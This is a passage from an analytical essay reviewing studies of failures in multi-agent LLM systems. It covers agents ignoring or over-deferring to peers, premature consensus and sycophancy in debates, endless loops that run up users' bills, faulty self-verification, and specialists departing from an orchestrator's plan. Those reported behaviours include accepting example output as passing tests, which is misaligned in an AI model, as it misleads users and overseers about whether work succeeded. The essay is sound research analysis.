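Later in the first Matplotlib run, HyperAgent's Executor, which runs the code, sent the Planner some test output and said it was just an example. The Planner thanked the Executor for running the test and treated the tests as passed.

This is the closest of the three to excess deference. The Planner accepted something that wasn't evidence, even though the message gave it grounds for doubt. But the Executor had been honest about what it sent, so the Planner could equally be said to have ignored another agent's warning. Both descriptions fit because the Planner took in only half of the message. It may simply have misread the message, without considering whether to trust the Executor. The annotators mention the exchange in their summary of the run, but neither of their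 labels covers it, and an automatic count of verification failures or ignored input would miss it.

### Most labels for ignored input come from one weak model

Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, 100 times for each combination. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 2024, and CodeLlama-7B, which is from 2023 and less than a quarter of the size. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which each failure mode appeared.

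| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed role | 4 | 45 | 1 | 12 |
| Ignored other agent's input | 2 | 42 | 12 | 40 |
| Disobeyed task specification | 35 | 76 | 12 | 94 |
| Task derailment | 9 | 76 | 0 | 57 |
| Loss of conversation history | 1 | 46 | 0 | 23 |
| Conversation reset | 2 | 50 | 0 | 9 |
| All labels, fourteen modes | 293 | 801 | 213 | 580 |

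When the model in ChatDev was changed to CodeLlama, the number of runs labelled "ignored input" rose from two to 42, and the number labelled "disobeyed role" rose from four to 45. The CodeLlama runs had eight labels each on average. The model also lost the conversation history in 46 of them and restarted the conversation in 50. A model that can't keep track of a conversation will fail to act on what other agents say in it, so the labels for disregard here mostly reflect a lack of ability rather than independence.

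The counts also differ between systems. With Qwen, agents ignored input in 12 MetaGPT runs and two ChatDev runs, but disobeyed specifications in 12 MetaGPT runs and 35 ChatDev runs.

These runs also strongly affect the headline figures. The paper doesn't give the total number of labels in the dataset, but its other figures allow an estimate. The 400 runs with open models have 1,887 labels. Of these, 96 are for ignored input, including 82 from CodeLlama. For AG2 with GPT-4o, Cemri and colleagues report between 2.2 and 3.1 failures per trace, depending on the benchmark. If the other 1,242 traces average three labels each, the whole dataset has about 5,600 labels, of which roughly 107 are for ignored input. CodeLlama would then have produced about three quarters of the ignored-input labels in 12% of the traces. Its share would fall below half only if the other traces averaged more than five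 labels each. That is unlikely, because Cemri and colleagues found fewer failures with GPT-4o and Claude than with the open models.

By the same estimate, disobeyed role and ignored input together make up about 1% of the labels on the other 1,242 traces. This is close to April's 0.67%, so most of the rise to 3.4% probably came from adding the open models, especially CodeLlama. For GPT-4o and models of its generation, 1% is a better guess at the narrow count than 3.4%, but it is based on so few labels that it could easily be off by half.

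### Labels on newer models

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. The runs used Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025. Cemri, Pan and colleagues had posted a first version of the analysis in December 2025.

These runs had only one agent, which used tools to diagnose faults in server systems, so it had no peer or orchestrator to disregard. The analysis gives no figure for ignored input. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which adapted MAST to single agents, dropped the "disobeyed role" category and reinterpreted "ignored input" as a failure to carry information from one step to the next.

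The two remaining modes were breaking the task specification and task derailment. Agents often broke the specification, for example by departing from the required tool format or order of steps, and still found the cause of the fault. Derailment was rarer but a strong sign of failure. It appeared in about a quarter of Kimi K2's failed runs, often because a tool returned a minor error and the agent abandoned the incident to debug its own scripts. In those cases the agent got distracted and was not rejecting anyone else's instruction.

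The ITBench runs also give a reason not to treat incorrect verification as a stand-in for deference. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, report how often it appeared with the same three models:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The agents that worked alone were too quick to trust their own conclusions, and this failure mode separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other. Agents in multi-agent systems presumably do the same, so many of their verification failures would occur even if they never deferred to one another.

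Jha and colleagues also report shares for all fourteen modes and describe them as prevalence rates across their own runs. The shares match MAST's final figures to the decimal, including 1.9% for ignoring another agent, even though those runs had only one agent. The figures are evidently MAST's, so they can't count as a replication. The counts for each model are separate from these shares.

Two of their other measurements bear on disregard. They sorted the evidence an agent needed by whether the agent used it, ignored it or never retrieved it, and the ignored share was small. That suggests newer models usually act on relevant information once they have it. But agents running o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their own stated plans in more than half of cases. Some lost track of earlier steps as the conversation grew, some never updated steps that no longer applied, and some stopped as soon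 as they settled on a cause. Agents that drop their own plans this often will probably drop an orchestrator's plan too, even if unintentionally.

*Ask Your Advisor* (October 2026) reports newer labels for multi-agent systems, and they look very different from MAST's. The study used Magentic-One with Gemini 3 Flash as the executor, which does the work, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as an adviser. A language-model judge labelled more than 1,600 failed runs, and the two dominant failure modes were ignored input and incorrect verification. Ignored input was much less common on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark where the executor succeeded in 72.5% of runs without help.

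So a failure mode that accounts for 1.9% of MAST's labels can become one of the most common when a system contains an adviser whose only job is to give input. Working alone on a set of software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the adviser solved 62% and the executor solved 18%, so the executor would often have done better to take the advice. This is the best evidence in any set of MAST labels that agents can be too independent.

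A sample of failures doesn't show that the executor usually ignored advice. It excludes runs in which the executor took good advice and succeeded, so ignored advice looks more common than it was. With a controller that chose when to consult the adviser, success on the software tasks rose from 18% to 48%, which could hardly have happened if the advice had no effect. The advice also reached the executor only through Magentic-One's orchestrator, which worked it into the next instruction, so the executor never saw any advice the orchestrator left out and could not have ignored it.

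*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives another reason not to infer a motive from such labels. For each of the ten MAST modes it examined, wrong reasoning about the state of the task was among the three most frequent origins. An executor that wrongly believes it has fixed a bug will ignore advice to keep working on it and approve its own faulty fix. A judge could then label this one mistake as both ignored input and incorrect verification.

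## Repeated steps and endless checking

Far more labels in MAST are for agents that keep working when they should have moved on or stopped than for agents that ignore each other. Needlessly repeated steps make up 15.7% of labels, and unawareness of termination conditions makes up 12.4%. Together they make up 28.1%, which is about fifteen times the share for ignored input and more than even the broadest count of disregard.

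Either failure can occur without the other. In the web-shop example, an editing agent that removes the tax from the cart, forgets doing so and tries to remove it again has repeated a step, even if the run then ends on time. If the agents agree that the tax is fixed but keep exchanging thanks and summaries, they have failed to stop when they should, perhaps without redoing any work. The two failures often occur together, so the 28.1% probably counts some loops twice.

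Repetition often wastes time without spoiling the result. Cemri and colleagues split 60 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT by outcome. The runs almost certainly used GPT-4o. The labels show a repeated step in four of the 22 successful runs and eight of the 38 failed ones. Missed stopping conditions appear in four failed runs and no successful ones. Cemri and colleagues infer that missing a stopping condition is very likely to derail a task, but four cases are too few to show that. The agents could also miss the stopping condition because they can't solve the task and so never reach a natural place to stop.

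### Do agents loop over checking?

MAST's three verification modes (premature termination, missing checks and incorrect checks) mostly record too little checking, and no MAST mode records too much. An annotator would presumably mark an endless review as step repetition, but that label doesn't show which step the agents repeated. The data therefore support the claim that agents often loop, but not that they mostly loop over verification.

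The runs with open models offer a hint. The counts are again out of 100 runs.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 97 | 35 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 97 | 3 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 25 | 47 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 67 | 51 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 69 | 32 | 56 |

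With Qwen, ChatDev almost always ran too long, while MetaGPT tended to stop too early and check too little. Many of ChatDev's repeated steps could come from its review and testing phases, but they could equally come from design discussions, because its agents hold the same kind of open-ended conversation in every phase.

Both systems used the same model on the same 100 programming tasks, so the difference must come from how the systems organise the work. The model matters too. MetaGPT repeated steps in 99 runs with CodeLlama, while ChatDev did so in six of 30 runs with GPT-4o, on a smaller set of tasks. These 400 runs are a quarter of the traces, but they supply nearly two fifths of the labels for both kinds of loop if the whole dataset has about 5,600 labels, as estimated earlier. The 28.1% figure would probably be lower without these runs.

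### The agent that kept replying "Continue"

Cemri and colleagues illustrate missed stopping conditions with a run on AG2. The agents were working on a problem about ribbon and gift bows that gave neither the amount of ribbon nor the size of a bow. The assistant correctly answered that the problem couldn't be solved without more information, but the other agent told it to continue. The assistant repeated that it needed more information, and the other agent kept sending the same message.

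This looks like an agent ignoring its peer, but the reply is scripted. The run used MathChat, an arrangement for mathematics problems in which a language model talks to a "user proxy agent" that runs its code. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *MathChat*, set out the proxy's rules:

- If the assistant's message contains code, the proxy runs it and returns the output.
- If the message contains a final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and no code, the conversation ends.
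- If the message contains neither, the proxy sends a fixed text that begins with "Continue" and asks the assistant to box its answer when it has one.

The toolkit's documentation confirms this. AG2's *Auto Generated Agent Chat* describes the proxy as replying automatically, and by default it never asks a human for input. AG2 also turns off language-model replies by default in the type of agent the proxy is derived from. Cemri and colleagues note that the proxy kept asking even though the problem was clearly unsolvable. A human reader could see that, but the proxy only checked for code and a boxed answer.

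The loop therefore depended on both a rule that made no provision for unsolvable problems and an assistant that kept answering. The assistant's only possible error was not putting a word such as "unsolvable" in the box, and its prompt hadn't suggested doing so. Otherwise it did well to keep to a correct conclusion under repeated pressure. A more deferential assistant might have invented a length of ribbon and boxed the result, ending the loop with a wrong answer. An annotator would then have had no reason to mark a missed stopping condition.

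To guard against repetition, MathChat's proxy adds a reminder to try a new approach when the assistant sends the same code twice or gets the same result. A message without code never triggers the reminder, so only a limit on conversation length could end the exchange about the ribbon. Wu and colleagues set that limit at 15 messages in their own experiments.

AG2's MathChat runs make up 597 of the 1,642 MAST traces, or 36%. Unless the experimenters changed the defaults, one of the two parties in each run was a program following these rules. It's unclear how many of the labels for missed stopping conditions result from this setup, but any such label on these traces could describe a gap in those rules rather than an agent's judgement.

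### How other loops start

Agents can redo work because there is no record that it was done. In one HyperAgent run on Matplotlib, the Planner wrote the same analysis of a bug twice, word for word, and the Navigator twice announced the same search for the same piece of code. The agents had failed to reproduce the bug, and the Planner finally decided to wait for a reply from the user. HyperAgent's Planner puts subtasks in queues for subagents to take. Without a reliable record of what the subagents have tried, it may queue the same search again. A subagent that repeats the search as told has deferred too much only if it could see that the work was already done; otherwise, the fault is in the record-keeping.

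Loops can also start when no agent has clear authority to stop. In ChatDev, two agents talk until either of them writes an agreed marker, so each can leave the decision to the other. Uncertainty about when to stop can also end runs too early. This often happens in AppWorld, and Cemri and colleagues suggest the cause is the lack of a predefined workflow that would make the stopping conditions obvious. These failures involve neither independence nor deference, unless an agent's prompt states when to stop and the agent decides to continue anyway. That would be excess independence if the extra work made the result worse.

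Endless checking most plausibly comes from a reviewer that always finds something to comment on. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's prompts, they told the code reviewer to identify issues and suggest improvements, but not what to do if the code had no issues. A reviewer that follows this instruction literally will return comments every time, and a programmer that acts on all of them will keep changing code that already works. The programmer defers too much if it had reason to think a comment was wrong or trivial, and more obedience would make the loop worse. We can't tell from MAST's labels how common this loop is.

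The simplest cause of repeated steps is lost context, where the agent no longer has the messages that show a step is finished. This involves neither independence nor deference. It can explain some of CodeLlama's repetition, but ChatDev with Qwen repeated steps in 96 of 100 runs and almost never lost the conversation history, so lost context can't be the main cause there.

### Loops that cost money

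Outside the laboratory, users often learn that an agent has been looping when they see the bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. The incidents come from public issue reports for popular open-source agent software, and each entry quotes a user or a maintainer. The catalogue includes single agents as well as multi-agent systems, and not every overrun was caused by a loop.

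Khan also collected 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit that a framework lacked, and sorted all 110 by mechanism. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks. In a retry loop, an agent or the software around it repeats a call that keeps failing, and the user pays for every attempt. The count of 27 is rough because two raters agreed only moderately on the mechanisms (kappa of 0.44).

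The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had got stuck in a loop of compacting its conversation history. Compacting condenses the history to make room and is meant to prevent the loss of context. One report of this fault refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025.

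These numbers don't measure how often agents overrun their budgets, because Khan searched specifically for reports of overruns. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 other popular projects not selected for budget problems and found candidate cases in 12, though only one person classified them. The main catalogue includes 15 entries from the first four months of 2026, so the problem didn't end with the GPT-4o generation.

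One mechanism, with 11 entries, is specific to delegation. Suppose two subagents share a budget with $1.00 left, and each plans to spend $0.80. If both check the balance before either pays, both find enough money, and together they spend $1.60. Khan reproduced this race in a small program, which overspent in all 30 trials. It never overspent when it locked the balance during each check and payment. Each subagent had respected the limit as far as it could tell, so stricter instructions wouldn't have helped.

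### What caps, exits and ledgers achieve

The usual remedy is an iteration cap, a maximum number of steps or messages. The widely used agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen all offer one. A cap eventually ends any loop, but it controls spending poorly because some steps cost much more than others. Khan ran a retry loop with a spending limit of about half a cent, and with step caps the overshoot reached 1,395% of that limit. The test puts step caps at a disadvantage because they count calls, not dollars, but Khan's catalogue shows that operators do rely on them to control costs.

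Tools that add up the cost after each call did better, but they let through one call too many. A program can instead estimate the maximum cost of a call in advance and refuse the call if it might exceed the budget. With a limit of two cents and Claude Sonnet 4, Khan's program never overspent in 30 runs, while the three frameworks and two cost trackers each overspent in all 30. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimates worked equally well. The default estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost, so the program can refuse calls that would have fit within the budget.

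These tests measured spending, not whether the agents finished their tasks. A cap on the conversation about the ribbon would have saved money, but the user would still have had no usable answer. Deciding what a system should do when it hits the cap is a separate problem. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's software for building agents, who said of runs that exceed their turn limit, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

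Another remedy is to let agents stop without an answer. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the MathChat prompt so that the assistant could put "None" in the box when a problem lacked data. On 200 problems, with six repetitions, accuracy rose from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o. The new prompt also had a clearer structure and told the assistant to verify its solution, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the "None" option. It does show that asking for more checking need not make results worse. For ChatDev, the researchers made the review cycle repeat but capped it so that it couldn't go on forever.

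A progress ledger is a running list of which steps the agents have finished, which have failed and which remain. In principle it should prevent repetition caused by missing records or lost context, if the agents read it and keep it up to date. Cemri and colleagues recommend better management of memory and state, and cite TapeAgents, a system that keeps a structured log of its agents' actions, but they didn't test such a log in their own redesigns or measure its effect on loops. A ledger also wouldn't have helped the assistant with the ribbon problem, because the conversation already contained the information the proxy needed and the proxy had no rule for using it.

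## Early agreement and ignored corrections in failed debates

MAST has no label for excessive deference, so debates are a better place to look for it. In a multi-agent debate, several agents, usually peers, answer the same question independently, then read one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks as debates and classified the errors in those that failed (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). The most common errors were agents agreeing too early and failing to act on corrections.

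### How the debates ran and how a model labelled them

The tasks came from eight benchmarks covering finance, medicine, general knowledge, ethics, programming and questions that require facts from several documents. Teams usually had three, five or seven agents. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They ranged from a three-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-OSS-120B, and none was released after 2025.

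Most debates outside programming lasted five rounds or fewer. From the second round on, each agent saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. A debate ended when all the answers matched. If they still differed after the last round, a moderator chose one. Some teams instead had a supervisor who asked questions and guided the discussion.

Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised the trace of each of these longer runs and proposed three to eight tags for what went wrong. Pitre and colleagues had fixed six broad categories in advance. They used language models to sort the tags into these categories and to develop finer labels, with some manual editing. Each trace received an average of 4.7 labels.

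The tagging prompt listed "premature consensus" and "failed recovery" as examples, which may have made those tags more common. As a check, three people described in their own words what went wrong in each of 200 failed traces before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the fine labels. This shows that the labels cover most of the errors people notice, but not that the model applied each label at the right rate. The automatic labels matched the annotators' agreed labels fairly well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84 for the fine labels.

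### Most successful debates contain errors too

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates that lasted more than one round. The table gives the share of runs with each type of error. The middle column covers the 2,277 failures outside programming, weighted to match the mix of benchmarks among the successes.

| Error | All failed runs | Failed runs, matched mix | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
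| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | 53.0% | 53% | 14% |
| Tool or evidence use | 44.5% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 14.2% | 18% | 35% |
| *Premature consensus* | 59.6% | 71% | 20% |
| *Persistent wrong framing* | 62.1% | 60% | 8% |

The last two rows are fine-grained labels within the broad categories. Premature consensus means agents settle on an answer, or follow the majority, without checking whether it is correct. Persistent wrong framing means they keep a mistaken reading of the problem after a correction or a competing reading appears.

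At least one error appears in 91.2% of the successful debates, so here too an error in a failed debate may not have caused the failure. Reasoning errors, for example, are equally common in successful and failed debates, though they look important if one reads only the failed traces.

The 94.9% rate of recovery failures follows almost by definition, because every one of these runs ended with a wrong answer after the agents had had at least one chance to revise. Persistent wrong framing has a similar problem, since a group that misreads the question to the end will rarely answer it correctly. Premature consensus is more informative because agents can also agree too early on a right answer.

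But the 71% and 20% rates of premature consensus come from different prompts. The prompt for failed runs was to explain why the debate had failed, while the prompt for successful runs was to identify any errors, without being told the outcome. Agreement looks more premature to a reader who knows the answer was wrong.

In another part of the same study, Pitre and colleagues paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions to train an early-warning system. A newer model labelled all 304 without knowing the outcomes and found premature consensus in 134, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates. Much of the gap between 71% and 20% therefore probably reflects harder questions and hindsight, although this sample favoured longer debates and included programming, so it doesn't refute the original comparison. The early-warning system correctly judged whether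 a debate had premature consensus in 66% of cases, while never giving a warning would have been right in 56%.

### Wrong majorities usually stay wrong

Pitre and colleagues also compared the majority answer in the first round with the final answer. This comparison covers all debates outside programming, including the successful ones, and doesn't require anyone to judge what counts as premature.

| First-round majority | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
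|---|---|---|
| Right | 35.04% | 3.62% |
| Wrong | 20.73% | 40.60% |

About a third of wrong majorities recovered, while about one in eleven right majorities ended up wrong. By this count, debate corrected far more majorities than it spoiled. But the medical questions inflate the recovery rate. Only 7% of those debates began with a right majority, and 63% ended with a right answer. The jump is so large that many first-round answers may have been missing or unreadable, since medical agents often gave reasoning without a final answer. If each set-up ran 100 questions, which matches the study's total, only about 27% of wrong majorities recovered outside the medical debates.

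An agent or minority that started with the right answer lost in 13.50% of debates and prevailed in 5.78%, so it won about three times in ten. It won 41% of the time in debates with three agents and 12% in debates with seven. It did worst on ethics questions, winning about 6% of the time. Stated confidence wouldn't have helped the other agents recognise who was right, because it rose by about ten points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by less than six in those that ended with a right one.

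Agents that follow the majority over a dissenter are not always deferring too much. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found a two-to-one split in 39.1% of cases across six benchmarks, and the minority was right in only 25.5% of those. An agent that knows only the vote count should follow the majority, even though it will sometimes give up a right answer. An agent defers too much if the dissenter offered a reason or evidence that it could have checked, and it followed the majority without doing so.

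Most wrong answers also had no correct minority to suppress. Debates ended wrong in 44.22% of cases, and a correct minority was suppressed in at most about three in ten of these. In most of the rest, no agent seems to have been right at the start. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it examined 100 failed debates by hand. It attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up but was not selected at the end. At most 18 fell into a separate category, in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus.

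Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a debate could end in a shared error even if the agents had no influence on one another. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing debates among three identical agents with a control in which the agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' answers. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common in the debates, depending on the model. When a group began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by only about one point with two of the models and had no clear effect with the third. The models were small, at 8 to 10 billion parameters, but the control makes this better evidence than Pitre's labels that contact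 between agents causes some of the false agreement.

A minority can also lose because it stops voicing its disagreement, in which case the trace contains no correction for other agents to ignore. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models the outcome of a discussion from how accurate a single agent is and how often agents withhold dissent. In the model, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if the withholding rate stays below a critical value.

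### Ignoring a dissenter to follow the majority

New errors peak in the second round, when agents first see one another's answers. Reasoning errors are more common in the first round, consensus errors in the second, and failures to recover in later rounds.

Pitre and colleagues measured whether one error tends to follow another with a ratio called lift:

lift = (rate of the later error after the earlier one) / (rate of the later error without the earlier one)

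After premature consensus, agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate of about 10% in debates of similar length at the same round without premature consensus. Premature consensus followed an ignored correction in 60.4% of cases, but this was only 1.22 times the comparison rate. Agents that had agreed too early were also 2.79 times as likely to ignore the result of a tool. These associations do not establish a cause, as the researchers acknowledge, because a hard question could make both errors more likely.

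The link between the errors makes sense, however, because an agent can commit both at once. Suppose a user asks five agents which of two bridges opened first. Two choose the north bridge, one chooses the south bridge and cites the opening dates, and two are undecided. An undecided agent that reads these answers and then chooses the north bridge has both ignored the dissenter and deferred to the majority. An annotator could fairly mark this as an ignored correction or as premature consensus. Whenever peers disagree, following one of them means disregarding another, so the number of ignored messages in a debate is a poor measure of how independent the agents are.

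The debate rules support this reading. A standard debate stopped as soon as all the agents agreed. If agents ignored a correction after premature consensus began, only some of them can have agreed by then, and at least one was probably still dissenting.

This reading doesn't fit every agent in the example. The two that chose the north bridge from the start may ignore the dates because they stick to their own answer, and each might have done so without the other's support. That would be excess independence. If the dissenter then gives up, it has deferred too much. A single case of minority suppression can therefore involve both errors, made by different agents.

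Pitre's labels don't separate these cases. In 32.8% of failed traces, agents agreed because others agreed. In 33.2%, the group failed to recover because it stuck to an earlier wrong answer or framing, which could have been an agent's own or a peer's. Only five traces have "dogmatic disagreement", the label closest to pure independence, and only one has "sycophancy" (agreeing with others instead of judging for oneself), the label closest to pure deference. But each tag could receive only one fine label, so most sycophantic agents were probably labeled as premature consensus. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work by Pitre that named sycophancy as a key factor in how much computation debate uses.

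In other studies, agents often stick to their own answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), newer models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, debated 50 opinion questions. They ended with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Yet when the instructions asked for a friendly tone, 70.7–96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the other agent. This shows that agreeable language in a trace is weak evidence of deference. It doesn't show that the agents were too independent, because the questions had no right answer and agents who agreed from the start had no reason to change theirs.

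Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, had a language model check 14,400 successful and failed runs of medical systems. In 98.42% of them, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. Because this happened in nearly every run, it can't explain why some fail, and it does no harm when the repeated answer is right. In 28.76% of runs, the final decision gave too much weight to an agent's role, for example by following a named specialist over the evidence. In 5.11%, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority. These rates may be somewhat high, because in a test on 400 cases the checker raised 48 false alarms and missed only six faults.

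An agent can tend both to defer to its peers and to keep its first answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppresses agents' own corrections, but that without it they lean towards their initial answer. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) separately estimates the influence of an agent's earlier verdict and that of its peers' verdicts. Agents can also change their answers without deferring to anyone, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares the changes that follow peer messages with those that happen when an agent reconsiders alone.

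In Pitre's debates, agents who switched to a wrong majority most plausibly deferred to it, while those who were in it from the start may just have kept their answer. The study logged every agent's answer in each round, so its data could be used to count both kinds of agent, but the published tables report only group outcomes.

### Evidence helped more than hierarchy or roles

Pitre and colleagues also ran the same questions through set-ups that differed in only one respect. Access to evidence had by far the largest effect. On two benchmarks that require facts from several documents, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and also reduced premature consensus and wrong framing. Without the documents, agents often had to guess, which gave them little reason to prefer their own answers to the majority's. Many of these failures thus began with missing knowledge rather than with agents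 deferring too much or too little.

Changes to the team's structure did much less. Going from three to seven agents reduced reasoning errors but not failures overall, and it led to more suppressed minorities. Hierarchy reduced oscillation, in which the group keeps switching between answers, but didn't reduce failures. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. Teams with roles were more accurate on one of the document benchmarks, but probably because one of the roles came with access to the documents. They answered 67–76% of questions correctly, compared with 32–39% for teams that saw only the question.

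Premature consensus, wrong framing and ignored corrections did not vary significantly with team size, roles, hierarchy or choice of model. Smaller effects may have gone undetected, particularly because up to half of the failed debates in some set-ups had no labels. Still, having a supervisor doesn't seem to be enough to make agents take corrections seriously.

### Why MAST gives a different picture

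Pitre's percentages differ from MAST's partly because they are shares of failed runs, while MAST's 1.9% for ignored input is a share of labels. Ignored corrections make up 3.3% of Pitre's 15,087 labels, or 8.4% with a related sub-label for corrections that agents ignored or only weakly adopted. Premature consensus makes up 15.1%. Measured as a share of labels, ignored messages are therefore still more common in Pitre's data than in MAST's, but less common than premature consensus.

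The tasks also differ. Most of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied give agents different jobs, such as programming and testing, so the agents have no competing answers to vote on. In a debate, every agent answers the same question and the run usually ends when they agree, so they have far more opportunity to agree too early.

Pitre's selection of runs also raises the share of errors that arise between agents, because the taxonomy leaves out 332 debates that failed after a single round. In those debates, the agents gave the same wrong answer before seeing one another's answers. MAST, by contrast, includes both successful runs and failures unrelated to communication. Pitre and colleagues say that their corpus doesn't fully capture software-development agents or long tasks in which agents interact mainly through files and tools. Orchestrators most often hand plans to subagents in those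 settings.

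## Following and departing from an orchestrator's plan

*OptAgent*, a January 2026 study of agents that manage energy use in buildings, compared an orchestrator's plans with what specialist agents then did. Plan adherence, the share of cases in which the specialists carried out the plan unchanged, was 82.7%. Accuracy was much lower in the remaining cases, but most of the system's total loss came from cases in which the specialists had followed the plan.

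### How the benchmark counted departures

The system has 11 specialists, each covering an area such as heating and cooling or running simulations. Together they can call 72 tools, functions that change or query a simulated building. In one example, a building manager asks how a more efficient cooling system and a larger battery would change energy use, cost and comfort. The orchestrator has to split this request into steps, choose a specialist and tools for each step, and extract the right numbers.

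The researchers wrote 53 test requests and listed the agents, tools, order of steps and parameter values they expected for each. The orchestrator could run on a different model from the specialists, and the five models available to each made 25 pairings: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 or 30 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the two centralized modes, out of three in the study, the orchestrator specifies the tools and parameters for every step. The adherence figures cover the 2,650 cases in those two modes (53 × 25 × 2).

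The specialists were free to change the plan. Their prompt asks them to judge whether the orchestrator's instructions are valid and to correct anything wrong or missing. A departure in this benchmark is therefore a judgement the orchestrator invited rather than disobedience.

The plans were also short, and the specialists read them just before acting. They may follow plans much less often on long tasks, since agents diagnosing IT faults abandoned even their own plans in more than half of cases.

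### Removing tools hurt, changing parameters may have helped

Accuracy here combines four scores, for choosing the right tools, agents, order of steps and parameters. It averaged 52.5% when the specialists followed the plan. The table shows how much accuracy differed from that average when they didn't. The case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of departure | Share of departures | Cases | Difference in accuracy |
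|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a tool | 59.0% | about 270 | −39.1% |
| Changed parameters | 20.3% | about 93 | +9.9% |
| Mixed changes | 17.2% | about 79 | −30.3% |
| Added a tool | 3.5% | about 16 | +1.9% |
| All departures | 100% | about 458 | −26.2% |

*OptAgent* doesn't say whether these differences are percentage points or relative changes, but they are almost certainly points. A drop of 26.2 points, to 26.3%, would make the average accuracy over all 2,650 cases 48.0%, while a relative drop of 26.2%, to 38.7%, would make it 50.1%. The paper's separate scores for the two centralized modes average 47.9%, which is much closer to the first figure.

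The paper's significance test also suggests that the drop is in percentage points. Its t-statistic of 11.3 implies a standard deviation of about 45 points if the drop is in percentage points, and about 24 if it is relative. The larger figure is more plausible because most runs either succeeded or failed almost completely.

The evidence for a gain from changed parameters is weak. It comes from about 93 cases, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.045) and was one of four comparisons. If the gain is real, the specialists who changed parameters were correcting the orchestrator's mistakes, and it would be wrong to count their departures as excess independence.

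Specialists departed from the orchestrator's plan more often when they were the more capable model. Adherence was 86.6% when the specialist was smaller than the orchestrator and about 8% lower when it was larger. Departures were associated with lower accuracy at every difference in size, by between 2.2% and 37.5%, even when the specialist was the larger model. The worst results came from specialists two tiers below their orchestrator.

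The specialists' prompt may explain why greater ability didn't help. It contains the specialist's task and the orchestrator's instructions for it, but not the user's request. A capable specialist could judge that a tool is unnecessary for its own step without knowing that a later step depends on the tool's result.

### Departures account for about a tenth of the shortfall

*OptAgent* does not report how much of the total loss comes from departures, but its figures allow an estimate. Average accuracy was 48.0%, which is 52.0 points short of a perfect score, and specialists departed from the plan in 17.3% of cases. If the departures caused the whole 26.2-point difference, they lowered average accuracy by 0.173 × 26.2 = 4.5 points, or about 9% of the shortfall. If the drop is relative, which is less likely, they account for 2.4 of 49.9 points, or about 5%.

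| Where accuracy was lost | Points |
|---|---|
| Specialists followed the plan | 39.3 |
| Specialists departed, but the loss would be expected anyway | 8.2 |
| Extra loss when specialists departed | 4.5 |
| Total | 52.0 |

The 4.5 points are a net figure, because helpful changes to parameters offset some of the harm. Counting only removed tools and mixed changes raises the figure slightly, to 4.9 points.

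Even if every run with a departure would have scored 100% had the specialists followed the plan, departures would account for less than 13 points, or about a quarter of the shortfall. The other three quarters arose in runs where the specialists did exactly what the orchestrator told them.

### Problems with the estimate

The estimate depends on a score that treats removed and added tools differently. The equation for tool accuracy is:

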